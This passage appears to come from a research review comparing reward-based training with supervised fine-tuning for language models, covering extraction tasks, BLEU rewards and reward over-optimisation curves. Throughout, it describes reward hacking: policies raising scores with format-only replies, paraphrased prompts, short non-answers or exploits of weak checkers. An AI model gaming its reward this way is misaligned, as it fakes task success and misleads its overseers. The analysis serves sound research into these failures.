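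Tan and colleagues attribute the last result to the policy rarely or never writing the secrets, so it was never rewarded for them. This protection comes from training the policy on its own outputs, and it wouldn't stop the policy from learning an annotator's choice of boundaries, because the policy produces each of four plausible extractions often enough for an exact-match reward to teach it the one the annotator prefers.

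An update that fits into very few numbers can't record many training examples. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this principle to calculate generalisation bounds, with the parameterisation from Morris and colleagues. These bounds concern the reward used in training, so they would not rule out a loophole such as "due to the company".

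### Labels too noisy to copy

*RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) tests both kinds of training on a task with many valid answers. Given a goal and part of an instructional video, a language model had to write the remaining steps. The reward is weak in the sense that it is crude. It uses sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to compare a plan with noisy narrations from 1.2 million videos, and scores how well the plan lines up with the best match. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, graded the finished plans on six criteria, which avoids the circular scoring in the causal extraction study.

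In one experiment, the researchers replaced the human step labels with labels that a vision-language model extracted from the videos. They tested a 3-billion-parameter policy on three datasets it had not trained on. After supervised fine-tuning on these labels alone, it scored 13.7%, well below the untrained model's 23.1%. After reward training with the same labels, it scored 36.0%, close to the 39.4% it scored with human labels.

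The reward calculation never uses the labelled continuation, which is largely why reward training held up despite bad target answers. Machine-made labels enter only through the list of steps already completed, which goes into the prompt and sets a baseline for the score.

The comparison on the video narrations is fairer because both methods used the same noisy source. When Seminara and colleagues extracted labels from the narrations for supervised fine-tuning, the score on familiar datasets fell from 31.4% to 12.1%. When they used the narrations as a reward, the score rose to 39.2%. So the narrations were much more useful for checking the model's plans than as a source of plans for it to learn from.

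Supervised fine-tuning also did poorly with only human labels, so noise is not the whole explanation. Seminara and colleagues attribute this to the policy having trained on clean histories but received machine-made ones at test time. In another version of the experiment, the policy took the video directly as input. Supervised fine-tuning on human labels then raised the score on the training dataset from 25.5% to 28.0%, but lowered it on an unfamiliar dataset from 36.5% to 28.6%. Reward training reached 27.2% on the training dataset and 37.1% on the unfamiliar one. The drop under supervised fine-tuning looks more like overfitting to one dataset, though the researchers ran this version at only one model size.

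The results on variety also fit the argument. Seminara and colleagues sampled ten plans for each of 100 prompts and had another model rate how much they differed. The untrained model scored 0.348, the supervised one 0.165 and the reward-trained one 0.373. Supervised fine-tuning apparently narrowed the policy towards one way of doing each task, while reward training did not.

None of this made the reward safe to optimise. An earlier version of the score rewarded text that matched the narrations even if it only repeated completed steps, so a policy could raise its score by paraphrasing its prompt. The researchers subtracted the score that the completed steps earned on their own. Without this correction, the result on unfamiliar datasets fell from 39.4% to 30.8%.

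### Forgetting that looks like overfitting

A policy can get worse on unfamiliar problems without overfitting in the usual sense. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test.

During supervised fine-tuning, a Llama model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140, then declined until training ended at checkpoint 1,100. Over the same period, its loss on new hands under the old rule kept falling. Jin and colleagues call the decline in accuracy forgetting rather than overfitting, because an overfitted model would also have got worse at new hands under the old rule.

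Reinforcement learning with a rule-based checker then recovered some of the lost skill. Jin and colleagues' explanation resembles the "last spring" example. A hand can have several correct formulas, and supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of all except the stored one, whereas the checker accepts any of them. Outside the card game, Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six out-of-domain benchmarks similarly fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.6. Since reinforcement learning rarely beat the early peak, stopping supervised fine-tuning sooner might have worked about as well.

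Recovery also depended on the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. In runs with Qwen on the card game, starting from checkpoint 800 raised accuracy under the new rule from 14.1% to 19.7%, while starting from checkpoint 1,500 lowered it from 14.1% to 7.7%. In the latter case, accuracy under the old rule rose from 61.1% to 67.5%, so reward training can evidently over-specialise a policy too.

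Starting reinforcement learning too early caused a different problem. When Jin and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning or kept it very short, they saw reward hacking, with the reward climbing while the success rate stayed low or flat. In a separate run without supervised fine-tuning, 400 steps of GRPO lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a safety test from 74.5 to 6.5, though its competition maths scores rose slightly.

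The bit count helps explain why a poor starting policy learns so little. If only one output in a hundred passes, each verdict supplies about 0.08 bits on average, and whatever trick first earns a reward can dominate the updates. Training on reference answers gets a policy past this stage. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned their extractor on references first, so it did not have to learn the task from the evaluator alone.

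### Is it the reward or the policy's own outputs?

Supervised and reward-trained policies usually differ both in where their training text comes from and in how much information they receive. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of forgetting, an effect related to overfitting, which they measured as the drop in accuracy on other tasks while a model learned a new one. Their design helps here because every method relied on an exact correctness check, which reinforcement learning used as the reward and supervised fine-tuning used to discard wrong training answers.

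When Llama-3.1-8B learned an arithmetic puzzle through supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle but lost 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzle without losing any on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings. Chen and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the policy itself generated at the start of each pass. This was at least as accurate as ordinary supervised fine-tuning and caused little or no forgetting. Training on answers generated only once, by the starting policy, did not have this benefit.

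That result can still fit the information argument, even though supervised fine-tuning on a policy's own answers trains on every token. If half of the policy's outputs pass the check, keeping only those changes its distribution by just one bit, because the policy was already likely to produce them. Learning from one's own outputs and learning from few bits are therefore partly the same explanation. Neither requires a weak reward, and the check in these experiments was exact.

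Distance from the starting policy may matter too. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting follows the KL divergence from the original model, and that reinforcement learning on the policy's own outputs tends to find solutions close to that model. Chen and colleagues report that forgetting did not always follow KL divergence in their experiments. Distance may still matter for the causal extractor, which was trained under KL limits whichever evaluator supplied the reward.

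### Varying only the reward

To isolate the effect of a reward model's weakness, researchers would need several runs that differ only in the reward model, with the same starting policy, algorithm, inputs and number of sampled outputs. They might, for instance, train reward models on 100%, 50% and 10% of the human verdicts and compare the resulting policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, because a weak reward may simply move a policy less. They would then measure the gap in output quality between training inputs and new ones, as judged by people or by a scorer unrelated to any of the reward models.

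If weaker rewards gave smaller gaps between scores on training inputs and new inputs, without lowering quality on the new ones, weakness itself would be part of the explanation. If every reward gave the same small gap and supervised fine-tuning gave a larger one, the cause would be something the reward runs share, such as learning from the policy's own outputs. A run with exact match as its reward would show how much depends on tolerating answers that differ from the reference. Da Silva and colleagues' runs with different numbers of labels are a partial test, but they lack the scores on training passages needed to measure the gap.

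Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) come closer to varying only the reward in *RLSR*. They trained three policies on two instruction datasets and rewarded each response for its similarity to the reference answer, as measured by an embedding model with either 33 million or 8 billion parameters. They kept the rest of the reinforcement learning set-up the same.

The larger embedding model produced the better policy on 65 of 108 benchmark comparisons. Policies trained with the smaller one still beat supervised fine-tuning on 78 of 108, so changing the training method seems to have mattered more than strengthening the reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the smaller embedding model did better in three of six pairings, all with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller policies do better with simpler rewards. The evidence is mixed, because the 7-billion-parameter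 policy did better with the larger embedding model on one of the two datasets.

The experiment does not measure overfitting directly, and the two rewards differ in more than size. For example, the small embedding model reads only the first 512 tokens of a response. Still, if a weaker reward protected a policy from overfitting, the policy trained with it should have had some advantage on these unfamiliar benchmarks, but overall it was slightly behind.

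A policy can also miss some gains if it isn't trained directly on references. IFEval checks whether a response obeys exact instructions, such as a word limit. Supervised fine-tuning on one dataset raised Llama-8B's IFEval score from 18.0% to 58.4%, while reward training alone reached 20.6% with the small embedding model and 13.7% with the large one.

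## Do simple rewards work in other extraction and generation tasks?

For causal extraction, da Silva and colleagues used a small reward model trained on human verdicts. Researchers working on other tasks have used even simpler rewards that involve no learning, such as word overlap with a reference answer or a count of the items extracted. Most of the resulting policies improved, but some of the gains look smaller against a fairer baseline, and the clearest failures came from rewards that did not depend on the right answer.

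### Six rules for extracting events

General event extraction covers any kind of event. The model must find the word that signals each event (the trigger), choose the event's type from a fixed list, copy out its arguments, such as who took part and when, and assign each argument the right role. *EAGER* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this task with six rule-based rewards.

The main one is extraction F1, which measures how well the triggers, types and arguments match the human annotation. Two others simply count. Suppose the annotation contains $n^*$ events and $a^*$ arguments, and the policy extracts $n$ events and $a$ arguments, which is $E^+$ events and $A^+$ arguments too many. The over-generation and coverage rewards are

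$$R_{\text{over}}=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{E^{+}+A^{+}}{n^{*}+a^{*}}\Big),\qquad R_{\text{cov}}=\frac12\Big[\min\Big(1,\frac{n}{n^{*}}\Big)+\min\Big(1,\frac{a}{a^{*}}\Big)\Big].$$

An annotation of the earlier sentence about falling sales might mark two events, "fell" and "opened", and three arguments, "Sales", "last spring" and "the new factory".

| Policy's output | Over-generation reward | Coverage reward | F1 on triggers |
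|---|---|---|---|
| The annotated events and arguments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus an invented event with one argument | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two wrong events with three wrong arguments | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy trained only on the over-generation reward could get the maximum score by extracting nothing, which the coverage reward prevents. Coverage alone would reward listing every possible event, which the over-generation reward discourages. Both rewards only count events, so invented events could satisfy both, and the policy also needs extraction F1 to reward correct content. F1 already falls when events are missing or superfluous, so the two counts mostly change the size of the penalty for each mistake.

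The remaining rewards check that the output is valid code, that each extracted phrase appears word for word in the text, and that arguments are not too long. The length check gives partial credit, which can be a drawback if the policy learns to give half-right answers. As described, it also gives no reward unless some span is too long, so "the new factory opened" would receive 0.42 and the exact "the new factory" would receive zero. Extraction F1 rewards the exact span instead, and boundary mistakes stayed rare in the error counts, so the flaw seems to have done little harm.

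Training on all six rewards removed 6,639 errors across the test sets compared with training on F1 and valid format alone, but the policy also missed 956 more arguments. Every combination of rewards in the study led to fewer false extractions and more omissions.

EAGER's policy averaged an F1 of 30.79 over seven datasets, against 16.51 for supervised fine-tuning. This is weak evidence of how the two kinds of training compare, because supervised fine-tuning barely changed the model, which had scored 16.35 beforehand. On six of the seven datasets, a larger model with 13 billion parameters scored exactly the same before and after supervised fine-tuning. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was probably too low.

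EAGER's lead over earlier reinforcement learning methods is also uncertain. In the main results, the best of these methods averages 25.64, about five points behind EAGER. In the appendix's detailed scores, a different method, EventRL, averages 27.40 and EAGER averages 30.04, which would cut the lead to 2.6 points. However, the EventRL row may be mislabelled, because its scores closely match those of EAGER's own run with only the F1 and format rewards.

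The extra rewards helped only when combined with another part of the method. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, so the model learns nothing from an input when all the sampled outputs get the same score. To spread the scores out, EAGER gives each attempt a different set of irrelevant event types to choose among. With this change, training with all six rewards scored 30.79, compared with 27.36 for the F1 and format rewards alone. Without it, all six scored slightly lower than those two, 22.54 compared with 23.56.

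The policy was trained on all seven datasets, which come from news, medicine and cybersecurity, and was tested on other texts from the same datasets, so EAGER does not test new domains. Its final score is the same measure that the main reward optimises, calculated on new texts. This avoids evaluating the policy with a learned scorer that was also used to train it, but it can't show whether the policy's outputs were valid where they differed from the annotation.

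### Other extractors, and unfamiliar text

Before EAGER, the same team tried a simpler combination of rewards in *Aligning Instruction-Tuned LLMs for Event Extraction with Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They rewarded a policy for valid format, task performance, and agreement with the input text, measured by BM25, a search-engine formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The conference abstract reports consistent improvements on three standard datasets but gives no figures and mentions no test on new domains.

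An older system, *ChatUIE* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), needed no reference answer at scoring time. The researchers used PPO to train a 6-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model whose only inputs were the instruction, the source text and the extraction. They trained the reward model on pairs of good and bad extractions, some of which they made by replacing a correct answer with one of a confusable type. They got more examples by having ChatGPT grade extractions from outside datasets.

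Reinforcement learning raised F1 from 94.23 to 95.70 on CVs, from 73.79 to 75.58 on relations between entities, and from 70.48 to 73.01 on event arguments, averaged over five random seeds. On event arguments, the policy extracted more but a larger share of it was wrong, with recall rising from 63.93 to 72.39 and precision falling from 78.53 to 73.63. Part of the gain may come from the outside data, which the supervised policy never received.

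Xu and colleagues tested their system on three unfamiliar datasets, where it beat the original chat model by 9 to 19 F1 points. They left the version without reinforcement learning out of this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

Later work gives better evidence about new domains. *Agents-K1* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter extractor for about an hour with a rule-based reward. On named entities from domains outside its training data, the extractor reached an F1 of 0.604, about the same as a model eight times its size without this training (0.601). The gains did not extend equally to relations. On one relation dataset, the small extractor scored 0.318 and the large model 0.477.

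*R1-RE* (2025) trained a model to classify the relation between two entities, using rewards that a program could verify. The model kept its performance on other tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning noticeably reduced it. In *LA-RL* (2026), a policy that extracted relations from scientific papers beat its supervised counterpart by 6.68 F1 points on familiar material and 19.87 on unfamiliar material. The policy also reviewed its first answer before giving a final one, and even a generic version of this review brought a large gain on unfamiliar text, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

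These results fit the idea that supervised fine-tuning ties a model more closely to its training set, but none of them compares a weak reward with a strong one.

### Word overlap as a reward for open-ended writing

Simple rewards suit extraction because a good answer has to reuse words from the source text. General instructions such as "write a short speech" allow far more variety. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained policies on such instructions in *BLEUBERI*, using BLEU, a word-overlap metric from machine translation, as the reward.

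BLEU measures the share of an output's words that also occur in the reference, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. With "the new factory opened late" as the reference, "because the new factory opened late" scores 0.76 and "the new factory opened" scores 0.78. BLEU therefore ranks the answer missing "late" slightly above the one with a harmless extra word.

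Such errors matter less in longer texts. Chang and colleagues took 889 pairs of chatbot answers for which users had picked a favourite, and used other language models to write reference answers. With five references per prompt, BLEU scored the user's favourite higher in 74.2% of pairs. A learned reward model with 8 billion parameters did so in 76.7%, and choosing the longer answer matched the user's choice in 65.1%.

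BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where two correct answers may look quite different. The sample also excluded answers over 512 tokens. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) cites several studies in which overlap metrics correlate poorly with human preferences on long outputs. The BLEU results and these studies may both be right for the lengths they cover.

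Chang and colleagues trained on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. They ran GRPO once with BLEU as the reward and once with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4.1 mini then judged the policies' answers on four benchmarks, and the table shows the averages. The policy in the second supervised column took as many update steps as the GRPO policies.

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, equal steps | Random reward | Learned reward model | BLEU reward |
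|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 25.8 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | – | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the learned reward model with two starting models and fell 2.4 points short with the third. The random reward barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the policies were learning something from BLEU itself.

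It is doubtful that GRPO with a BLEU reward beats supervised fine-tuning on the same references. With both Qwen models, it beat one supervised pass but lost to longer supervised runs. No comparison is entirely fair, because GRPO also uses computation to generate eight answers per prompt. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers, however the policy learns from them.

On the creative part of one benchmark, BLEU did nearly as well as the learned reward model, although relying on a single reference might be expected to hurt creative writing. The larger Qwen policy scored 66.7 with BLEU, 67.2 with the learned reward model and 60.4 after one pass of supervised fine-tuning. On an automatic fact-checking measure, BLEU-trained answers scored higher than those from the learned reward model on two of three question sets, and about the same on the third.

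Two people compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen policies without knowing which reward had been used in training. One judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The second judge therefore preferred the answer from the policy trained with the learned reward model in 47.5% of cases, and if more than 5% of their verdicts were ties, they preferred the BLEU-trained policy's answer less often than that. Both judges were co-authors, although neither had set up the comparison. The evidence suggests that the policies are similar in quality, but it is too limited to show that they are equal.

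Nothing in these results looks like severe reward hacking. The smaller Qwen policy began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", but that word appears in under 1% of the references, so it would add little to the BLEU score. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in the model, and the policies trained with the learned reward model developed a similar tendency to use "Sure!". Training lasted only one pass over 5,000 prompts, so it is unclear how well BLEU would work under much longer optimisation.

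### Rewards without the answer

A reward as simple as BLEU can work much worse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. On questions about charts, a reward that checked only the format of the response rose 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. With rewards that also used the correct answer, accuracy rose more than four times as much per unit increase in reward.

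Accuracy went up, though a large multiple can partly reflect a low starting score. The policy was still over-optimised, because a separate judge, a much larger vision-language model, rated its responses as getting worse overall compared with those of the supervised starting policy.

The study compares rewards more directly on questions that a model should answer or refuse depending on the risk. An outcome-only reward uses a label for whether the question is harmless. If it is, any reply other than a refusal gets 1.5 points. The reward also subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 for replies of more than five words. A careful 100-word answer to a harmless question therefore gets 0.6, while a six-word reply with no useful content gets 1.54.

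The answer-aware reward lowers the non-refusal bonus to 0.5 and adds three times the square root of the fraction of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. If the long answer contains half of those words and the short one 4%, their rewards become 1.72 and 1.14, so this crude measure ranks them correctly.

For the 2-billion-parameter policy, the judge classed 42.6% of responses as reward hacking under the outcome-only reward and 25.5% under the answer-aware reward. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 18.3% and 11.9%. On a ten-point quality scale, the smaller policy ended 0.98 points below its supervised starting point under the outcome-only reward and 0.21 points above it under the answer-aware reward.

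The whole improvement can't be attributed to the reference, because Yao and colleagues also changed the points for refusing. They also gave their judge the same reference answers that the better reward used, which may have favoured policies whose answers resembled them. Even so, the gap is large at the smaller sizes and has the same sign at all four.

Yao and colleagues added another crude check, which gave extra reward for naming objects from a list of what the image contained and penalised content words found in neither that list nor the reference. Reward hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at every model size. On chart questions, using a vision-language model to check whether the response fitted the image lowered the reward hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The tasks differ, so this is not a clean comparison of the two checks, but a policy can clearly name objects without using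 them to answer the question.

### What the reference answer contributes

When the reward doesn't use a reference answer, a policy can score well on almost every input with a neat format or a short refusal. A reference makes that much harder, as it probably did for stock phrases in causal extraction. The policy then has to predict something about each reference answer, and attempting the task is usually the easiest way to do so. ChatUIE shows that a reward can work without a reference, at least for modest gains under a KL penalty, but its reward model had learned from correct extractions in the same datasets.

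The protection depends on how the reward makes the comparison. EAGER's two counts use the human annotation, but invented events could satisfy both. Yao and colleagues' word-coverage term does not penalise wrong words beyond the length penalty of 0.01 per word. Suppose a reference has 50 distinct words and the reply already contains 25 of them. Matching one more adds about 0.042, so adding a word raises the expected reward whenever the word has more than a one-in-four chance of being in the reference. BLEU is harder to exploit this way because every unmatched word lowers the score, and correct words in the wrong order match few of the reference's longer word sequences.

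BLEU and similar metrics have not always been safe to optimise. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that earlier text generators trained on metric scores learned to maximise them with disfluent text. Metrics that compared meaning instead of words greatly reduced the problem. Chang and colleagues credit their better results to stronger starting models, better references and newer training algorithms, which suggests that their policy avoided the problem partly because it already wrote fluently.

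A milder form of the problem still appears in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025), which trained a model to answer questions about recordings, using a different overlap metric as the reward in each run. Each metric improved most when it was the reward, usually with somewhat worse results on the others. Using BLEU as the reward gave the best average score, but a policy trained on any of these metrics evidently learns some of that metric's peculiarities along with the task.

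The references also have to suit the metric. In a smaller experiment by Chang and colleagues, training the larger Qwen model on references from its original instruction dataset gave a benchmark average of 45.3. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the policy, the average was 34.6, barely above the untrained model's 34.3. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so it often could not reach the length that BLEU required.

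BLEU also does worse with poor references. When a half-billion-parameter model wrote them, BLEU agreed with users on only 60.9% of pairs, less than a rule that picks the longer answer. The successful runs used a crude comparison rule, but people or much more capable models wrote the reference answers. A reward model trained on few or faulty labels lacks that help unless it is also given a good reference, so BLEU's success is weak evidence that such a model would work.

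## Does a weaker reward model lead to more over-optimisation?

Word-overlap rewards such as BLEU worked well when outputs were compared with good reference answers and training was short, but this is weak evidence about long training against a poor reward model. More direct tests change the reward model and keep the rest of the set-up fixed. In these tests, the true reward usually peaks earlier and at a lower value when the reward model is weaker, although a less accurate reward model has sometimes produced a better policy.

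### The rise and fall of the true reward

The standard measurements come from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used a gold reward model in place of human judges. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score counted as the preferred answer. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and PPO in others. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

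One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 draws, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, and the gold model makes mistakes too. With 30,000 draws, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

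Averaged over many questions, the curves are smooth. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let the starting policy's gold score be zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the initial benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ measures how quickly losses reduce that benefit. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) They found both formulas by trying different curves, not by deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

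The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. That gives a safe distance of $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and a best true reward of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The table shows these values for two invented reward models with $\alpha=1$.

| | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| KL divergence at the peak, in nats | 6.25 | 1.56 |
| Draws needed to get there | about 1,400 | about 12 |
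| True reward at the peak | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| True reward at $d=2.5$ | 1.25 | 0 |

Doubling $\beta$ halves both the safe distance and the best true reward. The number of draws needed to reach the safe distance falls by much more than half, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. At 1,400 draws, the true reward is at its peak with the first reward model but back to its starting value with the second.

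For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, small changes in it can move the peak a lot. With $\alpha=1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces the distance at the peak from 4.5 to 2.7 and the true reward there from 1.8 to 1.4.

### Smaller models and fewer labels

In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. So a small reward model was about as useful as a large one early in training, and the difference appeared later, where it could easily be missed in a short run. With best-of-n, both coefficients varied with size.

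When Gao and colleagues kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied its training data, proxies trained on more comparisons also produced higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Chance corresponds to a loss of 0.693, and the average proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655. A reward model below this threshold hardly restrains a policy, because it gives the policy almost no direction. The exact threshold may be specific to this set-up. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models need just as many comparisons to pass it, but they note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

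Gao and colleagues tried a policy with 6 billion parameters and found that its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's, though it started out better and gained less. Over-optimisation apparently depended on how well the proxy matched the gold model, not on how the proxy's size compared with the policy's.

All of this evidence comes from reward models imitating another model built on the same GPT-3 architecture. There is less evidence from human comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that larger reward models trained on human preferences were better at telling stronger policies from weaker ones. This suggests that larger reward models are more robust, but it doesn't show where true quality would have peaked.

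Mahmoud and colleagues ran a more recent test with reinforcement learning. Their two medical runs differed only in the model that checked answers against the criteria. They tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose until about step 350 and then stayed level.

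Across the medical and science runs combined, the weak checker wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. Both checkers made nearly the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements. The weak checker in this experiment therefore mostly had more of the same loopholes. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited it at rates that grew similarly.

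A stronger checker did not completely solve the problem. Three leading models compared whole answers without the criteria. They rated the trained policy's medical answers below the original model's by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale after training with the weak checker, and by 0.95 points after training with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

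*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall in a similar set-up. On unfamiliar medical questions, its policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Retraining the reward model as the policy changes should delay the fall. Gao and colleagues' formula implies this if the coefficients stay the same between rounds, and the benefit would be greatest where $\beta$ is large. But the policy may over-optimise a weak reward model just as fast after each retraining. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared a proxy that learned from an expert model's written feedback with one that learned only from the expert's numerical scores. Each update to the scores-only proxy restored its agreement with the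 expert, but the policy still over-optimised it within 200 steps in every round.

### Why noise alone would not cause a fall

The simplest model of a poor reward is the truth plus random error. Suppose the proxy reward is $\hat X = X+Z$, where $X$ is the true reward, $Z$ is an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Choosing the output with the highest proxy reward then favours outputs that are good and outputs that the error happens to flatter. The expected true reward of an output with proxy reward $\hat x$ is

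$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the error and the true reward have equal variance, an output that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. If the error's variance is three times the true reward's, the expected true reward is 1. The table uses the formula to give the expected gain from best-of-n, in standard deviations of the true reward.

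| Draws | No error | Error variance equal to the truth's | Error variance three times the truth's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.93 |

Each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before, and the gains are smaller throughout with a noisier reward model, but the values don't fall in any column. If all errors were like this, a weak reward model would be inefficient but otherwise safe, however hard one optimised against it.

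Since the gold scores in their experiments did go down, Gao and colleagues conclude that there was another cause. They attribute the drop mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and continues to do so well past the point where extra length helps. On this interpretation, $\beta$ reflects how inaccurately the reward model scores unfamiliar outputs, and larger reward models have a lower $\beta$ because they score them more accurately. This interpretation fits the data, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately.

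The size of the reward model's rarest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose frequency drops at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose frequency drops more slowly. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

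Heavy-tailed errors are much more dangerous. Suppose an output's error exceeds any large number $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in one output out of 100 raises its average proxy reward by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08 nats. It could get the same increase by producing errors above a million in one output out of 100,000, at a divergence of roughly 0.0002 nats. Even a very tight KL limit would therefore not rule out a large rise in proxy reward with no improvement in the outputs.

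Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found scores that looked light-tailed. A reward with a fixed range, such as pass or fail, can't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that errors in practice are not independent of the true reward, in which case their reassuring result for light tails does not apply.

Random mistakes in the labels differ from random errors in the scores because a network trained on faulty labels computes a fixed function. It makes the same mistake every time it sees the same output, and a policy can learn to trigger that mistake. This may be why label noise can cause a fall in performance that would not occur under the simple model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the labels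 were wrong and performance got worse beyond 16 draws.

The true reward does not always rise and then fall. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) showed that when a system uses a reward model without further training, the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours.

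### How much optimisation can the labels support?

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026 from a simplified model. Imagine a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a share $p$ of the answers eligible. A policy may use $M$ comparisons to choose among them, but its average KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards must not exceed $K$. Its expected gain over the base policy then satisfies

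$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof combines two limits, one from the divergence and one from the data.

1. Under the base policy, the reward of the chosen answer is normally distributed around the average. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the gain of any policy within divergence $K$ to at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, for every positive number $t$. The bound is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
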